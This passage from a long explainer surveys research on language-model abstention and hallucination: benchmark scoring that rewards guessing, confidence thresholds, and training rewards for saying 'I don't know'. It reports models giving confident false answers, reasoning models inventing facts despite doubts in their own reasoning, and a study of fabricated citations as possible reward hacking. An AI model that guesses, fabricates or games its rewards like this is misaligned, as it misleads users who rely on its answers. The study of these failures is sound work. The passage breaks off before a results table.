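The version-space methods are closer to proof than to statistics, since they deduce each answer from the examples and the list of rules. Their weakness is that the list is an assumption that nothing in the system checks. A verifier for mathematics also starts from premises, but people have examined those for much longer.

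For most questions about people and events, though, no sound verifier exists, so an archive has to choose between a statistical rule and no rule. A measured selective risk of 5% is far more useful to its readers than an unmeasured risk.

### When the questions change

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another. Suppose a wrong answer loses L = 3 points and a system answers whenever its confidence is above 0.75. If new questions are harder and only 55% of those answers are right, each answer scores 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8 points on average. The system would do better to abstain on everything, but its confidence scores do not reflect this.

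Terven and colleagues ran into this problem. They fitted their second model to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then used it without adjustment on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It still beat the simpler confidence filter but scored lower than a system that always abstained. Their grading required an exact match with a listed answer, so it may have marked some valid answers wrong, and the true score may be somewhat higher. They cite an earlier study by Kamath and colleagues, who found that a similar filter benefited from training on some questions outside its usual subject.

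Conformal abstention loses its guarantee when the questions change, because the change breaks exchangeability. To restore the guarantee, an operator has to collect new questions with known answers and choose the threshold again.

Version-space methods are more robust in this respect. If later poets submit more books of about 50 pages, the system unsure of the page limit will abstain more often, but it won't make more mistakes. It fails only if the rule itself changes, for instance if the jury raised the limit in 1995.

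### Unequal effects across groups

Raising the confidence threshold can improve overall accuracy while lowering it for some people, and a designer may not notice. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in image and text classifiers, using five datasets in which a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

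On all five datasets, overall accuracy rose as coverage fell. The group with the lowest accuracy often did not share in the improvement:

- For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the shortcut was gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.
- For the X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- For sentence pairs, where the classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to 50%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

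Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero, so the remaining answers are mainly right if most of a group's margins are positive and mainly wrong if most are negative. They prove that for a large family of symmetric distributions, abstaining more always raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%.

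Suppose margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 1 in Group A, which supplies 90% of the cases, and −0.5 in Group B. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 31% | 79% |
| Coverage with abstention | 52% | 38% | 51% |
| Accuracy among the answers given | 96% | 18% | 90% |

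An operator who saw only the last column would conclude that the threshold works well.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than the imaginary ones for the worst group, so even where abstention helped every group, it helped the better-served groups more.

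A training method called group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst-performing group, worked better. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training example, which many organisations don't have or may not collect.

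Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't make the classifier usable for Group B. Its accuracy there is below 31% at every threshold, so with L = 3 it should never answer for that group. Abstaining prevents the errors, but if the classifier reads X-rays, every patient in Group B then has to wait for a doctor. Jones and colleagues left open whether unequal coverage is fair. An operator can at least measure the inequality by reporting coverage and selective risk for each group as well as overall.

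## Why scoring by accuracy produces confident false answers

Suppose a language model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Ranking models by accuracy, the share of all questions they answer correctly, puts the model that guesses first.

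Any penalty above 1/9 of a point per error would reverse the ranking, because the guesser's 36 errors come with only four extra right answers. With a penalty of a full point, the guesser would score 28 and the abstaining model would still score 60.

Two OpenAI models show the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave both models the questions alone, then again with an instruction to guess if unsure.

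| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, the older o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. Only about 9% of these additional answers were right, close to the 10% in the invented example.

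Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, give two reasons why models hallucinate. Early training makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and these persist because the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing. Most of this argument appeared earlier in their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

### From writing to classifying

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text is false, and the model may repeat it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would still make errors even if every sentence in the collection were true.

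They can't prove this for every possible model, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites its (true) training text. But both are bad at matching how often each piece of text occurs, which is the goal of pretraining.

The proof connects writing to a classification task called "Is-It-Valid", in which a program sees a statement and has to decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid and appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors, all equally likely. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The theorem is:

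error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the text.

For example, there are 365 statements of the form "Anna Berg was born on 1 January", one true and 364 false. A model that has learned nothing about her gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a classifier the model rejects them all. It is right on the false half of the test and wrong on the true half, an error rate of 1/2. When it generates a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, or about 99.7% of the time. Since δ is 0 here, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, which is also about 99.7%.

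The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts it writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Likewise, if the classifier fails to recognise the true date, the mistake affects only the true half of the test, but nearly everything the model writes about the date is false.

The theorem helps explain which errors to expect, because researchers already know a lot about what makes classification hard. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the opposite case with photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no program could learn to label them with the pet's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

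### The calibration assumption

The theorem is informative only if δ is small. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements it accepts and the share of real text made up of those same statements. If they make up 30% of the model's output and 20% of real text, δ is 0.1. Scaling their probabilities down would then improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should remove most of the difference if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

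This is calibration to the frequency of text, which is different from calibration of stated confidence. A model that abstains on every birthday it doesn't know can still state its confidence accurately, but it no longer writes about birthdays the way people do. If the text always gives a date and the model always answers "I don't know", δ is 1. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is then below zero, so it doesn't rule out that this model makes no errors.

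The theorem therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues write that a model with good later training should not hallucinate, and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate by counting. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the whole training set. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least:

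sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the birthdays in a very large training set appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term lowers this minimum for smaller sets. With δ at 0, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million.

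The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many birthdays the model never saw, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher on an island sees 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species that she sees. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species new to her is then about 20%. In the same way, a training set with many facts that appear only once is probably missing many more. The model may still have memorised all the birthdays it saw once.

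A counterpart to the theorem shows that a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training set and picks at random for the rest has an error rate only slightly above the minimum. The estimate is therefore close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

Some of the assumptions are unrealistic. The proof treats the training set as a collection of ideal dialogues whose questions resemble those users will ask. Kalai and colleagues admit that real training data are not like this and expect even more errors when the assumption fails. They also cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns, which largely confirmed the relationship between hallucinations, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data.

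Invented references don't fit this explanation well. A published book or article usually appears in many places, such as catalogues, web pages and other people's bibliographies, so few references should be singletons. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They count this as a separate cause of error, in which the model is badly suited to its task. Their clearest example is a program that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to begin with "He" or "She", the program gets at least half of the endings wrong.

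### Why adding "I don't know" to the data is not enough

Putting many examples of "I don't know" into the training text does not eliminate the minimum error rate. The proofs of that minimum, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, allow for such examples.

Suppose the training text answers 70% of questions about birthdays and responds to the other 30% with "I don't know". A calibrated model copies these proportions, so when asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen, it still names a date 70% of the time, and the date is nearly always wrong. The writers of the text abstained when they didn't know a birthday, which has little to do with which birthdays the model has seen.

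Raising the share of "I don't know" answers to 90% would reduce errors, because the model would name a date only 10% of the time. But if the share is the same for every person asked about, a calibrated model will also abstain 90% of the time on birthdays it has memorised. To abstain on the questions it can't answer, it needs further training that depends on what it knows.

### What the benchmarks reward

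Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods developers use to train models after pretraining reduce hallucination substantially. But they argue that developers have a reason not to adopt such methods fully, because making a model abstain usually lowers its accuracy, which most public rankings report.

When errors carry no penalty, a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks on four influential leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

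The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports the calibration of each model's stated confidence, but calibration can't replace a penalty for errors, because a model that answered every question falsely with a stated confidence of 0% would be perfectly calibrated.

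The survey is small, and one of the leaderboards has since stopped updating. It is good evidence that prominent tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much developers change their models in response.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule in the question. For example, abstaining might earn 75% credit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error. Evaluators can then run the same benchmark at several penalties, including zero.

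They tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Without a stated scoring rule, the method lowered accuracy for all four models. The error rates below are the accuracy minus the published score at a penalty of 1, so rounding may put them off by a point.

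| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the method | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the method reduced errors by about 30 points and right answers by 7 points, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it.

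With the scoring rule stated, the method improved the score of every model at every penalty:

| Model | Score at no penalty, before and after | Score at a penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When errors carry no penalty, abstaining has no benefit, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The gains in this setting come from that choice. This is a fair use of the stated rule, but it means that abstaining itself did not raise any model's accuracy.

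Even when the question didn't mention the penalty, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 at a penalty of 1. Stating the scoring rule in the question lets the same model compete on ordinary accuracy too, by guessing when instructed to.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by abstaining on everything. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

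### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even less response to penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers to mathematics, medicine and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 100, a model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on 10% loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

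Models may fail to abstain because they are overconfident or because they don't act on their doubts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They asked models for an answer and a confidence level, and varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. Neither the stated confidence nor the decision to answer changed much. The researchers then discarded every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the average result of all ten models at high penalties, so the models had not been acting on their own doubts. But all ten averages were still below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question, so the stated confidence was also too high.

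Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used Kalai and colleagues' exact wording on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. That increase alone does not show that the models had become careful, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

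Moon also showed models one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. So poor self-knowledge can't fully explain these models' behavior, although some of them seemed to trust their own estimate as much as the one they were given. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also changed their abstention rate very little. Moon did not test leading commercial models.

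The leading models in the Nature experiment responded more than this, but the studies differ in models, questions and wording, so it is hard to tell why. None of them refutes the case for open-rubric tests, since a test that models fail can still be a good target for developers. But they show that an operator can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to make a current model careful. Terven and colleagues add that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Whether training with such rewards works better is a separate question.

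### Is scoring the main cause?

The Nature experiment shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a useful method. It doesn't show that accuracy tests made the models hallucinate, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models for different leaderboards. OpenAI's own summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Human preferences could also encourage confident false answers, even without a leaderboard. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, new benchmarks alone would leave part of the incentive in place.

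In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate incentives from lack of knowledge by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, some only pretrained and some trained further. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the pretrained versions and 56.7% in the others. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the versions with further training than in the pretrained ones.

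A reward for answers that seem well sourced seems to have caused this. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The first test had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, and a repeat with three more versions had an 83% chance, so the failure to find one is real evidence against the prediction. A simpler possible explanation for the other results is that further training teaches models to follow instructions, including requests for citations they don't have. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and the study concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

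Accuracy scoring therefore seems likely to contribute to hallucination, but no experiment has yet measured how much.

### Unstated thresholds and hedged answers

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this and note that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Unlike tests with open rubrics, such tests could also measure whether a model can work out for itself that a mistake about an elevator's weight limit is worse than a mistake about an acronym.

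In some cases, an operator can set the threshold. The archive could decide how much harm a false report of a prize would do and put the rule in its standing instructions, so that its readers never have to. Setting the threshold is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same question may come from a quiz player or from someone writing an obituary.

Some answers also don't fit the categories "right", "wrong" and "no answer". If the correct date is 30 September, "sometime in autumn" is true and may be useful, but a grader who expects a date has no obvious place for it. "I would guess 1987" is also hard to classify, because it gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle such replies.

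This is already a practical problem. Moon compared a language model that graded replies by their content with a program that searched the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one model, the language-model grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search classed 1%. A benchmark that penalises errors but not abstentions could rank the same models differently depending on how it treats hedging. It might also encourage models to hedge everything, unless the grader can tell a useful partial answer from an empty one.

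### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI's summary lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. For example, a program that looks up answers in a correct database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem about pretraining, which covers only models that stay calibrated to their training text.

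In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject OpenAI's view. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, represents how words go together rather than how the world is. It has to produce a next word even when it has no basis for one, and it has no internal signal that the basis is missing. On their account, better rewards change how often the model invents things but do not remove the cause.

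Having to produce a next word doesn't force a model to answer a question, since "I don't know" is also a sequence of words. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it, but only as one more pattern of text. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that a model has no basis for deciding which questions to abstain on.

Moon's results count against that claim. When the 12 small models had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right. Moon then asked each model whether its own answers were correct, used known answers to turn the replies into probabilities, and kept only the answers with a probability above 50%. The models then answered 46% of the questions on average and got 71% of those right. Accuracy could not have risen this much if the models' judgements of their own answers had contained no information. But the information was limited. Almost three in ten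 of the remaining answers were wrong, and when Moon set the probabilities using one collection of questions and applied them to another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than abstaining on everything.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also point to their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's answers against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when one fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This is strong evidence that an external check can work where such a store exists, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to reduce hallucination. The checker will also reject true answers that are missing from the store.

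*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes a position between the two, arguing that basic limits guarantee some hallucination and that scoring which rewards guessing adds more. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work that points to a trade-off. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

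Much of the dispute is therefore about coverage. A system can avoid false answers if it may abstain as often as it needs to, but it will sometimes withhold correct answers. No system can answer every question correctly, because the evidence for some answers no longer exists. If every record of the 1987 prize has burned, better training won't let a model determine whether Berg won, but the model could still learn to abstain when asked.

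## How well language models abstain, and what training changes

A language model may need to abstain because nobody can answer the question, as with the 1987 prize if its records have burned, or because other people know the answer but the model doesn't. For example, if the minutes for 1986 survive in a box that nobody has scanned, an archivist can name that year's winner but a language model can't. Researchers usually test these two kinds of abstention separately.

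Confusing unanswerable questions with questions beyond a model's ability can make a careful model look bad. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to reply "I don't know" to problems it can't solve, such as very hard mathematics. Its developers tested it on AbstentionBench, which labels every question as answerable or unanswerable. If the model abstains on a problem that it can't solve but a mathematician could, AbstentionBench counts the abstention as a mistake.

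### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets that mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions have a false premise, an unclear meaning, an answer that depends on personal opinion, an answer that has recently changed, or no known answer. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final sentence of ordinary exam questions.

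A reply counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, so asking for the dog's weight counts, as does "I don't know". The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. A small language model classified the replies, and its classifications matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

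Recall varied among the 20 models and 20 datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. These models often invented the missing fact, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on solvable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

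A likely cause is that this kind of training rewards right answers and uses only problems that have them, so a model is never rewarded for pointing out that a problem is flawed. Results from the open model Tülu 3 fit this explanation. Its developers released a copy after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can check.

However, the 24% comes from only two models, and all 20 models in the study are now old. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three newer models on one dataset of each kind. The table shows their recall.

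| Why the question has no definite answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| The meaning is unclear | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| The answer depends on opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| The problem leaves out a necessary fact | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| The question has a false premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| The answer has changed recently | 73% | 36% | 20% |

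Missing facts and false premises are still hard for these models, though their developers have since released newer models. The samples also seem small. For example, the three figures for matters of opinion would match 12, 13 and 14 abstentions out of 14 questions.

The last row may be unfair. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed after the tested models' training data ended. A newer model may know the new answer, but if Pan and colleagues kept the old labels, giving that answer would count as failing to abstain. Pan and colleagues blame GPT-5.2's low score on overconfidence, but the labels could explain part of it.

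Reasoning training doesn't always harm abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstained better on such tasks when training rewarded efficient reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning didn't help, and suggests that the harm came from what the training rewarded.

### Questions whose answer the model doesn't know

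*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. All the questions have answers. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the net score runs from −100 to 100. A model should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. This is different from selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each receive 100 questions:

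| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 82 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/98 = 8% |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 9/90 = 10% | 9/19 = 47% |

Model A has a much higher hallucination rate, although it gives fewer wrong answers and its answers are far more reliable. Its rate is high because it lacks the right answer to only ten questions and guesses on eight of them. The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, not how often users will see a false one.

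Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the latest results, from the start of November. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of these models behaved:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
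|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. If wrong answers carry no penalty, Fable 5.1 is the better model. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45.

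A model with a very low hallucination rate can also have limited knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

Scores from before and after October 2026 are not comparable, because version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that most models therefore score lower without having got worse. Models had improved greatly on the old version. When it first appeared, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

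### Whether models have a signal of their own ignorance

A model can abstain on the right questions only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference and tested whether it affects abstention.

Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip much better than the questions' difficulty or subject did. When that confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

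This doesn't show that low confidence causes abstention, so the researchers directly changed the confidence of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions that it answered with high confidence and 25 that it answered with low confidence, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

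The experiment is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but less clear evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how strongly the model favored its best answer over the fifth option, abstention. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a bias toward or away from that option, which would change the abstention rate regardless of the model's confidence in its answer.

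The signal was also only weakly related to whether Gemma was right. As the researchers pushed the model from low to high confidence, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the answers it had been withholding were nearly as accurate as the ones it had been giving. A program that read the model's internal activity ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

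Unanswerable problems seem to be different, because models often notice what is wrong with them. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models on questions such as mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition. The models could recognise the flaw but still failed to abstain. AbstentionBench likewise found doubts in the reasoning of models that went on to answer. Liu and colleagues report that monitoring the model while it reasons, and intervening when needed, significantly raised abstention without harming performance on reasoning problems. For questions like these, it may be enough to make better use of what the model has already noticed.

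Research at Anthropic suggests how a model can fail to abstain on a factual question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to "known entities" could override this, sometimes wrongly.

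A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Suppose its training text contains many articles about a footballer called Anna Berg. A question about the 1987 prize won by a poet of the same name might then activate the circuits for a familiar name and switch off the default of declining to answer, so the model invents an answer. If this is right, models may give more false answers about somewhat well-known people than about people who never appear in their training text.

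### Training with three rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. A reward that gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, lower than the score for right answers, favours guessing, as scoring by accuracy does. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training with this kind of reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

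TruthRL instead uses three rewards, with the same values as the scores in AA-Omniscience: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the confidence threshold is 0.5. That suits a user who would accept one wrong answer for each right one, but it is too low for the archive, which would rather leave a prize out than print a false one.

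The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so it already treats hard and easy questions differently. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each of two questions:

| Attempts | Average reward | Abstaining, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.5 | 0.5 better |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.5 | 0.5 worse |

Training makes abstention more likely on the first question and less likely on the second.

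TIAR, the method Pan and colleagues propose, strengthens this effect. It calculates p̂, the share of right answers among the attempts that gave an answer, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for each abstention. In the table, p̂ is 1/6 for the first question and 5/6 for the second, so TIAR adds 0.67 for each abstention on the first question and subtracts 0.67 for each on the second.

Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after comparing the attempts, not in the reward itself. A higher reward for abstaining on a hard question would raise the group's average and make the one right answer stand out less. When they tried adjusting the reward directly, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

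Pan and colleagues describe the fixed threshold of 0.5 as a limitation of the three rewards, but TIAR doesn't remove it. Under TIAR, abstaining earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 0.5. TIAR only changes how strongly training favors abstaining below the threshold and answering above it. To move the threshold, a developer has to change the reward for abstaining in a way that doesn't depend on p. For example, a reward of 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.75. Pan and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues that does this with a reward of 2t − 1, which sets the threshold to t, a risk level that the user specifies.

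The measured benefit of TIAR is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the plain three-reward method on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, using a score that combines recall and precision. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well by chance about 36% of the time. TIAR's accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 parts. Each result comes from a single training run. A weaker version of the adjustment did worse than both the full version and no adjustment, which suggests that results vary widely between runs by chance. The claim that TIAR leads in "five of six" categories includes ties and categories where it won with only one of two base models.

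### Training a model to follow a requested threshold

Users need different thresholds, so one model that could follow any threshold given in the prompt would be useful. Terven and colleagues tried to train the open model Qwen3-14B to do this. They trained it at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at 65% and 85%.

They compared four versions of reinforcement learning. Two differed only in how many attempts the algorithm compares as a group. A third used the larger groups and also showed the model each question at all three thresholds. The fourth used the same prompts as the third but always calculated the reward as if the threshold were 75%. If a reward that depends on the threshold teaches the model to follow the threshold, the third version should do better than the fourth.

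The researchers also left the model as it was and used a separate step to decide which answers to release. One method relied on the model's own calibrated confidence. The other was the second model, trained to judge answers, whose gains on trivia questions appeared earlier. The results on 2,000 trivia questions were:

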